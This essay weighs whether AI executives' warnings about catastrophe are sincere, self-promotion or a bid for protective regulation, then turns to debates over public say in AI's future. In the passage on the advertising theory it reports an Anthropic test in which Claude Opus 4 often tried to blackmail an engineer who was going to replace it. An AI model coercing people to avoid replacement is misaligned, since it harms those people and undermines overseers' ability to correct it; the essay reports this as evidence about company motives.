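Companies that say their product might be catastrophic may be sincerely afraid, advertising its power, or seeking rules that keep competitors out. The same person can have more than one of these motives. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers.

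O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, wrote that he signed the letter because he agreed with it, and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He suspected that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid that the warnings are true. His knowledge of his colleagues is some evidence of their sincerity, but he and his critics are both guessing at each other's motives.

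Warnings made before the companies had anything to sell are better evidence of sincere concern. Shane Legg said in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up without a product, that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Advertising can't easily explain these statements, though fear of AI did help OpenAI attract its first donors. Private warnings are also stronger evidence than public ones. Sutskever's 2017 email about an "AGI dictatorship", for example, was not meant for customers or regulators.

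Some people have given up money or a position to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. Signing the July letter required no such sacrifice, and Anthropic's chief executive also signed it. The two departures show that some insiders are sincere, but they are weaker evidence about executives who stayed.

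The advertising theory also has some support. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. The decision made news around the world, and OpenAI released the model nine months later. A cautious company might have done this, but so might one seeking publicity. They should differ more in how they treat faults that put customers off. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in an invented scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to replace it. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had some reason to leave that out, though the story got a great deal of attention.

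If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they aren't working well. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that The News International reported in August 2026, more than three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70 percent distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. But the warnings could be aimed at investors or governments, and young people may distrust Amodei partly because they know less about him.

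In 2024 Amodei explained that he talked more about risks than benefits because people's actions could do more to change the risks. He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time promoting one's own business. His explanation is coherent, but it doesn't answer critics who say the warnings are themselves a form of promotion.

The theory that companies want shelter from competition is the easiest to test, because companies take positions on actual bills. California's SB 1047 would have required precautions against catastrophe, but only for models that cost over $100 million to train, which spared nearly all start-ups. In 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill and Musk supported it. After it was amended, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. A company that wanted shelter from start-ups had little to gain from the bill, so Anthropic's lukewarm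 support is weak evidence that it had another motive. Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for the most powerful models, but told senators in 2025 that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or liked the idea less once a government might act on it.

The most useful new evidence about motives would be how an executive responds to a proposed rule that clearly hurts their own company. If Congress offered Amodei a law that bound Anthropic but exempted a close competitor, he would have more reason to accept it if he feared AI than if he wanted protection from competition. Companies' internal forecasts of how each proposal would affect competitors would also help. But an executive's motives don't settle whether a warning is correct, because a sincere warning can be mistaken and a self-interested one can be right.

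### Who decides what a good future is

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the warnings serve the powerful, whatever the speakers believe. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which he published in December 2025, argues that executives who predict catastrophe present themselves as indispensable guardians, which helps them raise money and avoid democratic control. Meanwhile, he says, people neglect the harm that AI already does. Software directs the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and poorly paid moderators view violent material so that AI can learn to filter it out.

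O'Sullivan and Sacks accuse the companies of nearly opposite aims. O'Sullivan says the role of guardian requires "minimal regulation", while Sacks says the companies want regulation for their own benefit. Both could be right about a company that wanted rules that were weak but made it expensive for competitors to enter the market. But after O'Sullivan wrote, Amodei proposed a plan that lets the government block training, which fits O'Sullivan's account badly.

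His claim about neglect is partly testable. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured individuals' worries, but O'Sullivan is also concerned with governments. He notes that Britain set up an official body to study extreme risks, and that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strictest duties on developers of the largest models. Officials can't also use the time and money they spend on those risks to help warehouse workers.

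O'Sullivan wants the public to decide which kinds of intelligence to build. He suggests giving workers a say in the software that manages them, putting some computing power under public ownership, and letting citizens' assemblies decide on contested uses such as facial recognition. He says people can debate these questions without understanding how a neural network learns, just as they debate transport policy without understanding engines. Ireland's experience gives this some support. An assembly of 99 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the law. About two thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Superintelligence would be a harder subject, because much of the disagreement is about forecasts that experts can't settle either, and because one country's assembly can't bind other countries.

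Stephen Cave, who carried out the British survey with Coughlan and Dihal, has more faith in grand visions. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that avoiding an apocalypse is not enough, and that people must decide which changes they want from AGI. He calls for a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. There is good reason for the humility, since millions starved after Soviet leaders who were sure they knew what a good society looked like forced farmers into collectives.

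Cave's proposal would help with a weakness in the polls, which ask people to react to hopes that someone else has listed. But the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to a company that is building AGI, published his essay. The essay starts from the condition "If AGI is to transform society", while O'Sullivan wants the public to decide first whether anyone should pursue AGI. So far, companies have consulted the public on narrower matters. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They had a say in how the chatbot behaved but not in whether the company should build a stronger one. The respondents to Cave's 2019 survey felt they had no control over how AI developed. Some blamed the power of companies or governments, and others thought that nobody could stop technology.
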